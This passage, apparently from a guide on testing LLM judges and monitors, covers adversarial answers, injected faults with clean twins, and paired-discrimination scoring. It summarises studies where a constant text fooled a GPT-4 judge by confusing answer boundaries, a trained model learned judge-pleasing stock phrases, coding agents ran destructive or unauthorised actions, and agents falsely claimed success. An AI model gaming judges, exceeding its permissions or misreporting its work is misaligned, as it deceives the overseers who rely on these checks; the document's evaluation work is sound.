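The tests so far use bad answers that nobody designed to fool the judge. An adversarial test starts with an answer that is certainly bad and changes it until the judge accepts it. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, did this with a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every request. They tried it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a November 2023 version of GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 requests with those of a reference model.

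Constant answers containing only self-praise or a request for a high score won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers then wrote a text that made the judge misidentify which parts of its input were the real answers, and it won 76.8%. An automated search produced a version that won 86.5%. At the time, the best verified result for a genuine model was 57.5%.

These win rates are length-controlled, which means the benchmark adjusts them to remove the advantage judges give to long answers. Because the fixed text was short, this adjustment raised its score from 76.9%, so a correction for one kind of gaming made another look more successful. The same approach also beat the best recorded scores on two other benchmarks, Arena-Hard-Auto (83.0 against 82.6) and MT-Bench (9.55 against 8.96 out of 10). Keeping the test questions secret would not have prevented this, because the researchers tuned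 the text on a public set of requests and never used the benchmark's own.

The GPT-4 version in that experiment is long out of date, and newer evaluations often take some precautions. For instance, in their prompts for RewardBench 2, Usami and colleagues put each answer in its own marked section and told the judge to treat the candidates' text as untrusted data. They did not test these prompts against answers written to deceive the judge, so their results don't show whether the precautions work.

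The jump from under 1% to 86.5% was on one judge and one benchmark, and only the effort put into the bad answer changed. Ordinary sensitivity is an average over the errors a judge typically encounters, whereas an adversarial test searches for the error the judge is least likely to catch. Averaging the two makes little sense because the result would depend on how many adversarial items the evaluator included. A search that finds a bad answer the judge accepts shows a real weakness, but a search that finds none is weaker evidence, because a longer or cleverer one might still succeed.

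How much the worst case matters depends on how the judge is used. If a team uses it once, to score systems that nobody tuned against it, the average is the better guide. The worst case matters more on a public leaderboard, where developers have a reason to look for the judge's weaknesses. It also matters more in training, which searches for those weaknesses even when nobody intends it to. In one training run, Zhao and colleagues saw a model learn to produce stock phrases because the judge accepted them.

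Blocking the texts that fooled a judge last time gives little protection. Zhao and colleagues searched automatically for phrases close in meaning to one of their dummy answers, and GPT-4o accepted one of these phrases on 16.1% of grade-school arithmetic problems. After repairing a judge, an evaluator should therefore repeat the old items and search for new ones.

### A minimum standard

A weak judge can pass the simplest of these tests for the wrong reason. Of the Qwen2.5 models Zhao and colleagues compared, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest dummy answers. But its agreement with humans on real answers was barely better than chance (kappa 0.10). The 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted many more dummy answers but agreed with humans much more closely (kappa 0.83).

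A judge that catches obvious errors can still miss partial ones. Thakur and colleagues sorted one model's wrong trivia answers by type and checked how many of each type GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best judges in their study, caught. It caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those too vague to count as correct, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" and "Mary" without saying which. The WebArena judge made a similar mistake on a question about travel time. The reference answer was 63 minutes, the agent gave two figures that added up to 53, and the judge marked it correct. To measure how often a judge misses errors like these, the evaluator has to plant plausible mistakes in otherwise good work.

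## Making realistic known-bad items

An injected fault is a single known error that an evaluator puts into correct work. The evaluator keeps the original, called the clean twin, to compare how the judge treats the same work with and without the error. Changing a number or deleting a sentence is quick. Most of the effort goes into making sure the original was correct, the altered version is wrong, and nothing else reveals the edit.

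### The procedure on a small example

Suppose a company uses a model to summarise emails from suppliers, and a judge checks each summary against the email. One email reads: "We can supply 40 chairs at £25 each before tax, with delivery on 12 May. You can cancel free of charge until 5 May. After that we keep 20% of the price."

1. List the errors that matter. The evaluator collects mistakes from complaints and past corrections, and asks the people who read the summaries which ones would do harm. Here the list might include wrong amounts, wrong dates and missing conditions.
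2. Start from verified work. The model's summary gives the price as £25 but leaves out "before tax". The evaluator adds the missing words and checks every other statement against the email. Otherwise a judge that noticed the omission would appear to raise a false alarm on the clean twin.
3. Make one error. The evaluator changes £25 to £35. If the summary contained two errors, a flag would not show which one the judge had noticed.
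4. Update whatever must stay consistent. At £35 each, 40 chairs cost £1,400 instead of £1,000, and the late cancellation fee rises from £200 to £280. If the old total stayed in place, a judge could catch the error by multiplication without reading the email. If the real system makes slips of that kind, they belong in the set as a separate type of error.
5. Confirm that the error is real and that nothing else changed. A program that compares the two versions should find three changed figures and no other differences. Someone who did not make the edit then checks the new figures against the email. Some edits fail at this point. Changing "until 5 May" to "before 5 May" looks like an error, but the email doesn't say whether the 5th itself counts, so a judge could reasonably pass it.
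6. Grade the severity, using definitions written in advance. Overstating the price by £400 could make the buyer turn down the offer, so this error is serious. Misspelling the supplier's name would be minor.
7. Add a harmless-edit control. This is the clean summary, reworded without changing any fact. It should alter at least as much text as the faulty version does, and the same person or model should write both. If the judge flags both, it may be reacting to signs of editing and not to the price.
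8. Hold some items back from anyone tuning the judge. The email and every version of its summary go into the same group, since a person who has tuned a prompt on one version has already seen the facts behind the others.

| Version | Text | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | The supplier offers 40 chairs at £25 each before tax, £1,000 in total, for delivery on 12 May. Cancelling is free until 5 May and costs £200 after that. | Pass |
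| Injected fault | The supplier offers 40 chairs at £35 each before tax, £1,400 in total, for delivery on 12 May. Cancelling is free until 5 May and costs £280 after that. | Flag |
| Harmless edit | For delivery on 12 May, the supplier offers 40 chairs at £25 each (£1,000 in total), before tax. Until 5 May there is no charge for cancelling; after that it costs £200. | Pass |

### How construction goes wrong

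Realistic documents are longer and messier than this email. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they built 500 pairs of clinical notes, of the kind AI systems now draft from recorded consultations. The faulty note lacks a fact from the consultation in 298 pairs and contains an added or altered statement in the other 202. They concentrated on omissions because three earlier audits found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in such notes. The researchers work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, but they released the pairs and the prompts.

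The obvious source of clean twins was two public collections of consultations with notes written by clinicians. A model audited 98 of these notes against the transcripts and flagged every one for omitting or contradicting something material, with an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The 100% figure probably overstates the problem, because the audit used a single model with a strict standard and the notes in the first collection are brief by design. But even if half the findings were unfair, the supposedly clean notes would still average between three and six errors each, and a judge that flagged those errors would appear to be raising false alarms.

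The researchers built their answer key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts that a good note should contain without seeing any note, and the researchers ran three more model checks for unsupported facts, trivia and information that could not have come from the transcript. For real recordings, 19 of 57 lists still had material problems after a revision, partly because the model turned garbled speech into definite facts. Clearer instructions, a corrected input file and a rule for deleting disputed items reduced that number to four. The researchers also tested the method on consultations they had written themselves, where it recovered 646 of the 650 facts on their own lists. They then used the lists to repair the clinicians' notes, making an average of 16 to 19 edits per note. Seventeen of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check, and the researchers kept and logged them.

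Removing a fact proved harder than expected. Of 126 attempts to remove one completely, 71 passed checking. Clinical notes are repetitive, and about a third of the facts the researchers located appeared in more than one place. Of the 55 failed attempts, 29 left some trace of the fact elsewhere in the note. In an early version of the set, one note's conclusions still included "No clinical signs of pulmonary oedema today", which partly restated the fact that the edit was meant to remove. Twenty-eight attempts left a note that no longer read naturally, 18 removed another fact as well, and 15 removed text that did not state the target fact (some failed for several reasons). Part of the problem was vague targets such as "Past surgical and medical history", which covers many facts and so cannot be removed as a single one.

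Discarding the failures keeps the labels correct, but a set made only of complete omissions contains too few of the facts that clinicians repeat, because a fact that appears once is easier to remove. About half of the critical details that a note-writing system might plausibly get wrong appeared more than once. Fox and colleagues therefore also made partial omissions, which delete the main statement of a fact and leave another mention in place. Of 151 attempts, 114 passed. A careful reader may still find the fact, so whether a partial omission counts as an error depends on how people use the note.

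When the model that verified removals could see the transcript, it rejected good edits because the removed fact still appeared in the transcript, as it always does. The researchers had to withhold the transcript at that step.

Severity grades were also inconsistent at first. Two models grading the same details without written definitions reached a kappa of only 0.18. The researchers then wrote a procedure in which the grader checks, in order, whether the error would change what the next clinician does, whether it creates a safety risk, and whether it materially weakens the record. Two graders using it reached a kappa of 0.66. Both the models and the items had changed by then, so the procedure may not explain the whole increase, though agreement on the original items also rose, to between 0.50 and 0.56. A clinician from outside the study later applied the procedure to 12 findings, matching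 the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

Before tuning any prompts, the researchers split the material by consultation. They set aside 47 consultations, with 151 pairs, and used the other 65 for tuning. All 202 pairs with added or altered statements came from an earlier version of the set, while most of the omissions were new, so a difference in how well judges catch the two types could partly reflect how the researchers made them. Judges were much worse at catching omissions, and the gap did not shrink when the researchers left out the older omissions.

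### Three tools for generating controls

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) is one of several published software tools that automate parts of this work. It labels each edit according to whether the verdict should stay the same or get worse. There are 16 harmless edits, such as changing the tone of an answer or the order of the grading criteria, and seven damaging ones. One damaging edit adds a requirement to the user's request that the existing answer fails to meet, so the answer itself shows no trace of editing. A separate model checks each edit where a rule cannot, and rejected edits never reach the judge.

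Whether an edit is harmless depends on what the judge is supposed to assess. In the tool's worked example, the criteria rewarded depth, so the planning model left out edits that lengthen or shorten an answer. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 250 conversations from 1 to 10. Its verdicts changed 4.0% of the time when it scored the same item again, but 15.9% when the criteria appeared in a different order. The example's scoring rule could also make a judge look better than it is. It counted a one-point change after a harmless edit as no change, but any decrease after a damaging edit as a detection. A judge whose scores vary by a point at random would gain detections and no false alarms, so an evaluator should apply the same threshold to both kinds of edit.

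A judge's measured sensitivity to planted errors also depends partly on which model wrote them. On grade-school arithmetic, GPT-5.6 Luna judged 96% to 97% of the original answers correctly. It caught 41% of the damaged versions when Qwen 3.8 Max wrote them and 55% when Kimi K3 did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 49% and 68%, respectively. Across all the experiments, changing the writer moved detection by an average of 7.5 percentage points, but moved the response to harmless edits by only 0.5. Using two or more writers and reporting the results for each separately shows how large this effect is.

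*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND Corporation tool that rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the grading criteria but keeps its topic and structure, a change called a label flip. The tool compares label flips with harmless changes to spacing, wording and length. The flipped answers are likely to be easy cases because they are meant to be clearly wrong. On two of the three single-answer benchmarks, the judges did worst on tests that changed only the layout.

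The harness can also damage the record of an agent's work. One model plans a series of edits and another makes them in order, adjusting later messages to fit earlier changes. A person can then accept, correct or reject the result. Reviewers changed none of the edited single answers, but they had to correct 14 of the 16 damaged agent runs, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered with writing harmful behaviour. Three judges each caught 14 of the 16 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11, though these scores are rough because there were so few runs.

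The third tool plants the error in the source instead of the answer. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, used questions that a model answers from supplied passages. One passage reported that attendance at women's professional basketball games in the US had risen by 48%. A model changed the figure to 35% in every passage that gave it. Other models then answered the question from the altered passages, and the judges compared their answers with the original passages. The resulting error appears in an unedited answer, in the answering model's own words.

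In exchange, the evaluator has less control over which answers contain errors. Only 437 of 897 answers straightforwardly adopted the false claim. The rest gave both figures, refused, used the true one or said something else, so another model had to sort them. The researchers also couldn't assume that answers avoiding the claim were free of errors. People reviewed 25 flags on such answers that had looked like false alarms and found no definite false alarms. Either the judge had found a different real error, the sorting model had made a mistake, or the case was unclear.

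| Tool | What it produces | How it checks the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAWILE | Harmless and damaging edits to answers, requests, criteria and the judge's instructions | Rules, plus a separate model | Detection depends heavily on which model writes the edits |
| Judge Reliability Harness | Label flips, layout and length changes, edited agent runs | A model, then optional human review | Errors may be too obvious, and agent runs need much manual correction |
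| Eval-Pair Matrix | Answers that models wrote from altered sources | Five checks on the alteration, which 275 of 300 passed | About half the answers do not simply adopt the error, and there is no clean twin |

### Failures of different severity in agent runs

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research ran a much larger exercise in *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). It took real sessions in which AI agents wrote code and had a model insert failures of a chosen type and severity. The types were exposed passwords or keys, exposed personal data, destructive deletions, ignored instructions, and other safety or security problems. A filter removed implausible-looking sessions, such as those containing the result of a command the agent had never run, which left 2,904. Sixteen models then scored each session from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm).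 They were told which type of failure to look for, but not what had been inserted or where.

The judges differed systematically in how harshly they scored. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full process on live data, making changes that were hard to undo. The reference severity was 8. In another session, an agent saved a website token that is public by design, and the reference severity was 2.

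| Judge | Unauthorised run on live data (reference 8) | Public token saved (reference 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If scores of 7 or more triggered an alert, GPT-5.5 would flag both sessions and Opus 4.8 would flag neither. With the cut-off at 5, Opus 4.8 would be right about both. Over the whole set, Opus 4.8 ranked sessions by severity better than any other single judge, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference. A judge can therefore rank failures well and still miss serious ones at a cut-off chosen for another model, so each judge needs its own cut-off, set using controls of known severity. Averaging repeated scores from the same model did little to correct this bias. Averaging scores across models from different companies worked better because their biases partly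 cancelled out.

Only 45 sessions in the set have the top severity of 10, because catastrophes are hard to insert plausibly into ordinary coding work. The mix of failures also reflects what Apollo chose to insert, so a judge's average performance on the set does not estimate how well it would do on failures that arise in real use.

### Do planted errors stand in for natural ones?

A judge might catch planted errors but miss the ones that systems really make. Mutation testing, which checks whether software tests catch small artificial faults called mutants, has faced the same objection for decades. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) tested this objection using 230,000 mutants and 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs.

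For each real fault, the researchers compared the developers' test suite with and without one test that exposes the fault. If mutants are a good substitute, adding that test should also catch more mutants. It did for 73% of the real faults. For 25 of the other 95, a stronger version of an existing type of mutation would have helped, such as one that swaps two inputs of the same kind. Seven needed a new type. For the remaining 63, the researchers could think of no simple mutation that would represent the fault.

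Just and colleagues also found that test suites which caught more mutants were more likely to catch the real fault. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, pointed out that larger test suites catch more mutants and more real faults because they contain more tests. When they compared suites of the same size, the correlation became weak, and fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults. Even so, the suites with the highest mutation scores found significantly more real faults than randomly chosen suites of the same size, so mutants were useful for improving a test suite even though they were poor predictors of exactly what it would catch.

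The 73% figure does not apply to judges, which read text instead of running programs. But differences in how readily judges flag errors can confuse the comparison, as differences in size did. A judge that flags readily will catch more planted errors and more natural ones, so the two rates will rise together across a group of judges even if the planted errors are unrealistic. Comparing judges at the same false-alarm rate removes this effect. Some natural errors may also have no simple edit that reproduces them, just as 63 faults had no matching mutation.

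Planted errors can be too easy to catch because they read badly. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests automated reviewers of scientific papers, had people rate 50 contradictions that a model had written into papers. The raters judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. The paper argues that the poor fit should make the test easier, so a reviewer that still does poorly has a real weakness. A high score would be less informative.

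Errors that look natural one at a time can still be unrepresentative as a group. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 faulty programs written by a model for real students' work. They also rated the model's errors as more plausible than the students'. But about two thirds of the model's errors were mistakes in conditions or at boundaries, while the students' errors were far more varied. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) similarly found that models' mathematical errors fell into tighter clusters than people's. The paper suggests that this helps explain why judges struggle with real human reasoning.

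Planted errors are sometimes harder to detect than real ones. Papadakis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which hand-planted faults were much harder to detect. An evaluator therefore has to compare a judge's results on both kinds directly, because results on planted errors alone could overstate or understate how well it catches real ones.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested how well artificial errors cover natural ones. For each of 100 solutions in which a model had made a multiplication error, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial errors at the point of the mistake. The model's own error was nearly always among them. Training on the artificial errors still failed to teach models to correct themselves, so close coverage did not guarantee that what worked on artificial errors would work on natural ones. For prose, where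 exact matches are rare, an evaluator can sort real errors by type and look for types missing from the planted set.

Running the judge on natural errors as well is more informative, even if there are only a few dozen. If it catches 27 of 30 planted wrong amounts but only 15 of 30 natural ones, the planted ones are probably too easy. Fox and colleagues compared the two using 261 notes from commercial products, 87 of which had panel-verified omissions. None of the cut-offs they had set on planted errors worked on the real notes. After they reset the cut-offs, though, one of the methods that had done best on the planted errors still beat the best conventional judge. In that case, the planted set was useful for choosing between methods but not for deciding when to raise an alert.

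### When models plant and certify the errors

In most of these projects, one model writes the error and another confirms that it is an error. If neither model can detect a certain kind of mistake, the first will rarely write it, and the second will reject any item that contains it. The finished set then contains only errors that models can detect, so a judge built on a similar model will score well on it.

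Apollo acknowledges a version of this problem. Its reference severity ratings came from several models that had access to what the editing model had inserted, so a judge scores well if it agrees with those models, even when they are wrong. Staff adjusted the rating process until its results matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. This is reassuring about typical cases, but if they reused the same cases while adjusting the process, agreement on new cases could be lower.

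Using models from different companies reduces the problem. Fox and colleagues checked their complete omissions with two model families, which disagreed about at least one requirement in 36 of the 126 omissions. Asking a single model repeatedly would have hidden many of those disagreements. Some facts can be checked without a model. A program can confirm that only the intended words changed, and running code can show that it now gives the wrong result.

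People can check every item in a small set. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) manually verified that each of its 42 faulty solutions contained exactly one intended error. In a large set, people usually check a random sample. If a reviewer finds no mislabelled items among 50, up to 5.8% of the full set could still be mislabelled, at 95% confidence. Mislabelled items lower a judge's measured sensitivity. If one in ten supposedly bad items is actually fine, a perfect judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 90%.

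The sample should include items that the checking model rejected as well as those it accepted. Reviewing only accepted items can reveal false errors but will miss subtle real errors that the model rejected. If the reviewer finds many of these, the checking model has been making the test easier, and the evaluator should put them back.

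## Scoring each bad item against its clean original

An evaluator can measure how many of a judge's flags are due to planted errors by scoring both the faulty items and their clean originals. A 70% flag rate on the faulty items alone may overstate how many errors the judge detects, because the judge may be reacting to something that was there before the error, such as an abrupt tone or an unusual request. In that case, it will flag the clean originals almost as often.

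### Paired discrimination

Suppose two judges each score 20 faulty items and their 20 clean twins, one item at a time.

| Result for the pair | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags both items | 9 | 0 |
| Flags only the faulty item | 5 | 8 |
| Flags only the clean twin | 1 | 0 |
| Flags neither | 5 | 12 |

Judge A flags 14 of the 20 faulty items (70%) and Judge B flags eight (40%), so A looks better. But A also flags ten of the clean twins, while B flags none. Paired discrimination, written Δ, takes this into account:

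Δ = (pairs where only the faulty item is flagged − pairs where only the clean twin is flagged) / all pairs

For Judge A, Δ is (5 − 1)/20, or 0.20. For Judge B, it is 8/20, or 0.40, so an error raises B's flag rate by twice as much as it raises A's. Pairs where the judge flags both items or neither cancel out, so Δ equals the flag rate on faulty items minus the flag rate on their clean originals (for Judge A, 70% minus 50%).

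A Δ of 1 means that the judge flags every faulty item and no clean twin, and 0 means no detection. A judge whose verdicts are partly random will sometimes flag only the faulty item by luck, but it will flag only the clean twin about as often, so the subtraction cancels these lucky flags on average. A positive Δ could still come from the judge noticing signs of editing rather than the error itself, so the evaluator also needs harmless-edit controls.

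Capable models can also have a high flag rate and a low Δ. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, had models look for security holes in 1,000 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version. GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions but also 84% of the repaired ones, for a Δ of 0.09. Grok 4.3 flagged only 78% of the vulnerable functions, but its Δ was 0.22. For 37 of the 68 models tested, Δ was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and their flag rates ranged from 3% to 100%. Some of these low scores may be because the models saw each function on its own, since earlier research found that many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them.

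### A support desk with known faults

Mohammadi used Δ to compare judges on the simulated customer-support runs mentioned earlier, where a small Llama model flagged nearly everything. In each run, an agent handles a refund request. It can fetch the customer's record, the order and the refund policy. It can also check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case and reply to the customer. The agent is given a written procedure for when to take each action. In two of the six scenarios, the customer is due a refund, in full or minus a restocking fee. In the other four, the agent should escalate, for example because the order belongs to someone else.

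A fixed script acts as the correct agent. To plant a fault, a program changes one step in the script's list of actions and replays the list, so the tools' responses after the change are real. The refund tool is designed to pay out even if the agent never checked eligibility, as a real payment system might, so a run can break the procedure and still end with the right refund. The program produced 50 runs for each of six types of fault, and Mohammadi added 100 clean runs, for a total of 400. Nobody had to label the runs by hand because the program planted every fault.

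Five judges scored the items. The first was Qwen 2.5 14B, a small open model, shown only the request and the agent's final reply. The second was the same model, shown every step and instructed to check each one. The third used the majority vote of three such passes. The fourth was Llama 3.1 8B, given the same step-checking task, and the fifth was a program with eight rules.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Δ |
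|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.163 |
| Qwen 14B, checks each step | 86% | 0% | 0.829 |
| Qwen 14B, majority of three | 84% | 1% | 0.813 |
| Llama 8B, checks each step | 99% | 100% | −0.012 |
| Eight rules | 67% | 0% | 0.602 |

Δ covers only the 251 faults whose clean original was among the 100 clean runs, so it does not exactly equal the difference between the first two columns. Voting tripled the cost of the step-checking judge without a measurable gain.

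The reply-only judge's results vary widely by type of fault:

| Planted fault | Outcome still right? | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step-checking judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No | 34% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | Yes | No | 34% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | Only at full price | No | 74% | 0 | 1.00 |
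| Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | No | No | 76% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | No | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 0.18 |

On faults that led to the wrong outcome, the reply-only judge's sensitivity was 84%, but its Δ was only 0.393. Of its 105 flags on these faults, 55 were on runs whose request and reply were identical to the clean twin's. Even 0.393 is too high, because it excludes 41 of the 125 faults whose twins were not scored, and all 41 are of types that the reply does not reveal. Counting them as zero lowers Δ to about 0.26.

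Whether the judge flagged a run depended mostly on the scenario. Among the clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 requests for orders already refunded, but none of the other 50. The two types of fault with flag rates around 75% can occur only where a refund is due, while the two with rates of 34% occur in every scenario. The judge flags most refunds, even clean ones, so an evaluator who looked only at these rates might wrongly conclude that it is good at noticing skipped eligibility checks.

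This is also why each fault has to be compared with its own clean twin. Many of the faults are in scenarios that the judge tends to flag anyway, so subtracting its overall false-alarm rate (33%) from its overall sensitivity (61%) would give 0.28, well above its Δ of 0.163.

Two months later, Mohammadi reran the reply-only test with the same model on a newer version of the software that runs it. For the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, the flag rates fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, but Δ was zero both times.

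### Faults outside the judge's view

A judge's view is the part of the work and its evidence that it is shown. For the reply-only judge, the view is the request and the reply, and four of the six types of fault leave both exactly as they were. Its Δ on those faults has to be zero on average, for any model:

1. The judge's verdict depends only on its view, plus any randomness in how the model generates text.
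2. The fault does not change the view, so the judge receives the same input for the faulty run and its clean twin.
3. With the same input, the chance of a flag is the same for both. Call it p.
4. The expected Δ is therefore p − p, which is zero.

This is true for any value of p, so a judge that flags 76% of the faults and one that flags 2% both detect nothing if each flags the clean twins at the same rate. If the judge's verdicts are random, a small sample can still give a Δ slightly above or below zero. The chance of flagging only the faulty run and the chance of flagging only the twin are both p(1 − p), but the two counts won't always be equal. In Mohammadi's main runs, with settings that remove most randomness, the reply-only judge gave the same verdict on both members of all 151 pairs of this kind.

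A better model or prompt can't help if the judge sees the same text for the faulty item and its clean twin. An evaluator can find such faults before running the judge by comparing its inputs for the two items. If the inputs match, the flag rate on the faulty item doesn't measure detection. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) applied the same test to medical-record agents. Judges shown only the agent's answer flagged 56% of correct runs, and their Δ was −0.01 on faults that left the answer unchanged.

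The argument no longer holds if the judge can gather evidence for itself. A judge limited to the supplied text cannot see evidence such as files, database records and live web pages (*Agent-as-a-Judge*, 2026). A judge with the right tools could open the file or query the database, and might find a difference there. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could search the web or inspect a replayed copy of the files, databases and office documents an agent had worked on. These judges had an average F1 score of 0.72, which was 0.13 higher than the average for judges that only read text.

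Access helps only if the fault left evidence that the judge can inspect. If an agent skips the eligibility check and then correctly refunds the full price, the refund record is the same as in the clean run, so the judge would need a log of the agent's actions to see the difference. The argument also fails if the judge scores both versions in one conversation, because its second verdict can then depend on the first.

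The information a judge sees can be enough to answer one question but not another. In *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), five frontier models could detect almost every failure from records that left out the content of the agent's decisions, but without that content they never identified the step where the failure began.

### Faults that the judge can see but misses

Even when a fault changes the view, the judge can miss it. The step-checking Qwen judge received every invented promise in full, yet its Δ on them was 0.18, about the same as the reply-only judge's 0.16. Almost all of its detections came from one of the four invented promises the program drew on. The judge caught the promise about a €10 voucher in all eight runs, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

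In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, though no subscription appeared in the record. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and reported 92% confidence. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented promise in its explanation and accepted it. So even if a judge discusses the reply in its explanation, the judge may not have checked the reply against the evidence.

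Judges have similar trouble when agents falsely claim to have finished a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used a range of prompts to test whether five judge models could tell false claims of success from true ones. Even when the judge had the full task specification, the best combination of model and prompt scored at most 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

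The step-checking and reply-only judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they saw, so Mohammadi tested the two effects separately. When Qwen saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its Δ on the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged was 0.69. Telling it to check each step raised this to 1.00. When the judge saw only the reply, the same instruction left Δ at about zero, as expected from the argument above. With every step visible, the instruction helped the judge catch invented product codes and repeated order lookups, but it already caught every skipped check and wrong refund without it.

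It is uncertain how far these results apply to other judges, because they come from one simulated support desk and two small local models. With only 100 clean runs, the step-checking judge's true false-alarm rate could also be as high as 3.6%. The proof that Δ is zero for unseen faults doesn't depend on these conditions, but the share of such faults does. Two thirds of the planted faults leave the reply unchanged, partly because the program keeps the script's original reply. For example, after a wrong refund, the reply still gives the right amount. When Qwen played the agent in 60 further runs, all 20 of its replies about refunds gave the amount it had actually paid.

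Those 60 runs also contained a different mix of faults. Automatic checks found 13 faulty runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. These checks cannot detect two of the six fault types.

| Qwen 14B judge | Faulty runs flagged | Other runs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 11 of 13 | 18 of 47 | 46 points |
| Checks each step | 6 of 13 | 4 of 47 | 38 points |

In the same series of tests, the step-checking judge had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops, but it caught only six of these 13 faulty runs. The seven it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, whereas the planted early stops ended with an obvious holding message. Thirteen runs are too few to rank the two judges, but the step-checking judge did not have the large lead it had on planted faults.

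### Two scales with the same name

Fox and colleagues, who built the pairs of clinical notes described earlier, define "paired discrimination" differently, as the share of pairs in which the judge scores the faulty note lower than its clean original, with ties counting as half. A judge that detects nothing scores 0.5.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the two scales are easy to convert. A pair is a tie if the judge flags both items or neither. Judge A in the first example put five pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, and tied on 14. Its share is (5 + 7)/20, or 0.60. In general:

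share of pairs in the right order = (1 + Δ) / 2

| Judge | Δ | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| No detection | 0 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 14B, reply only | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Judge A | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B, checks each step | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Perfect detection | 1 | 1 |

Confusing the scales can make a weak judge look useful. One of Fox and colleagues' yes-or-no judges, asked whether notes were accurate and complete, scored 0.539 on notes with omissions. If that score were a Δ, it would show a sizeable ability to detect omissions. The actual Δ is about 0.08, and the judge flagged 40% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the clean ones. A paper that reports "paired discrimination" should therefore state which value represents chance.

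### From pairs to single items

In ordinary use, a judge scores one item and has no clean twin to compare it with. A judge that puts every pair in the right order may still have no cut-off that separates bad items from good ones. Suppose a judge scores two clinical notes, each with and without an omission:

| Note | Clean version | Version with an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Short, routine consultation | 0.98 | 0.95 |
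| Long, complicated consultation | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Each faulty note scores below its clean original, so the judge gets a perfect 1.0 on the pairs. But flagging every note that scores 0.95 or below catches both faulty notes and also flags the clean note from the long consultation. Lowering the cut-off to 0.92 removes that false alarm but misses one of the faulty notes. This happens because the omission lowers each score by 0.03, while the two clean notes differ by 0.05.

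Fox and colleagues found this problem with a judge that lists the facts from a consultation and scores a note by the share it covers. The judge ranked 81.7% of the pairs with omissions correctly. But on single notes, the best cut-off with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less caught only 20.9% of the omissions, because an omission hardly lowers the score. With a similar method, clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929, since only one fact out of about 38 was missing.

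Cichoń and Dmitruk make a similar point about code. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six open models, and it ranked the vulnerable function above its repaired version in 81% to 82% of pairs. The models' own written verdicts ranked the pair correctly in only 50% to 57% of cases, counting ties as half. The classifier's result shows that the activations contain some useful information, but ranking two versions of a function is easier than deciding whether a single function is vulnerable.

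A Δ calculated from yes-or-no verdicts applies more directly to single items, because the judge has already applied a cut-off. If Δ is 0.80, the judge must have flagged at least 80% of the faulty items and at most 20% of the clean twins. But a Δ of 0.20 could come from a judge that flags 20% of faulty items and no clean ones, or from one that flags 90% of faulty items and 70% of clean ones. The first judge misses most errors, but its flags are worth following up, while the second also flags most good work. The evaluator should therefore report both flag rates beside Δ.

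## How many controls are needed and how to correct a pass rate

Running the controls gives an evaluator estimates of two rates, the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. These estimates come from a limited number of items, so the true rates may be quite different. The evaluator needs to know how different they could be before using the estimates to calculate the number of errors from a reported pass rate.

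### What a small control set can show

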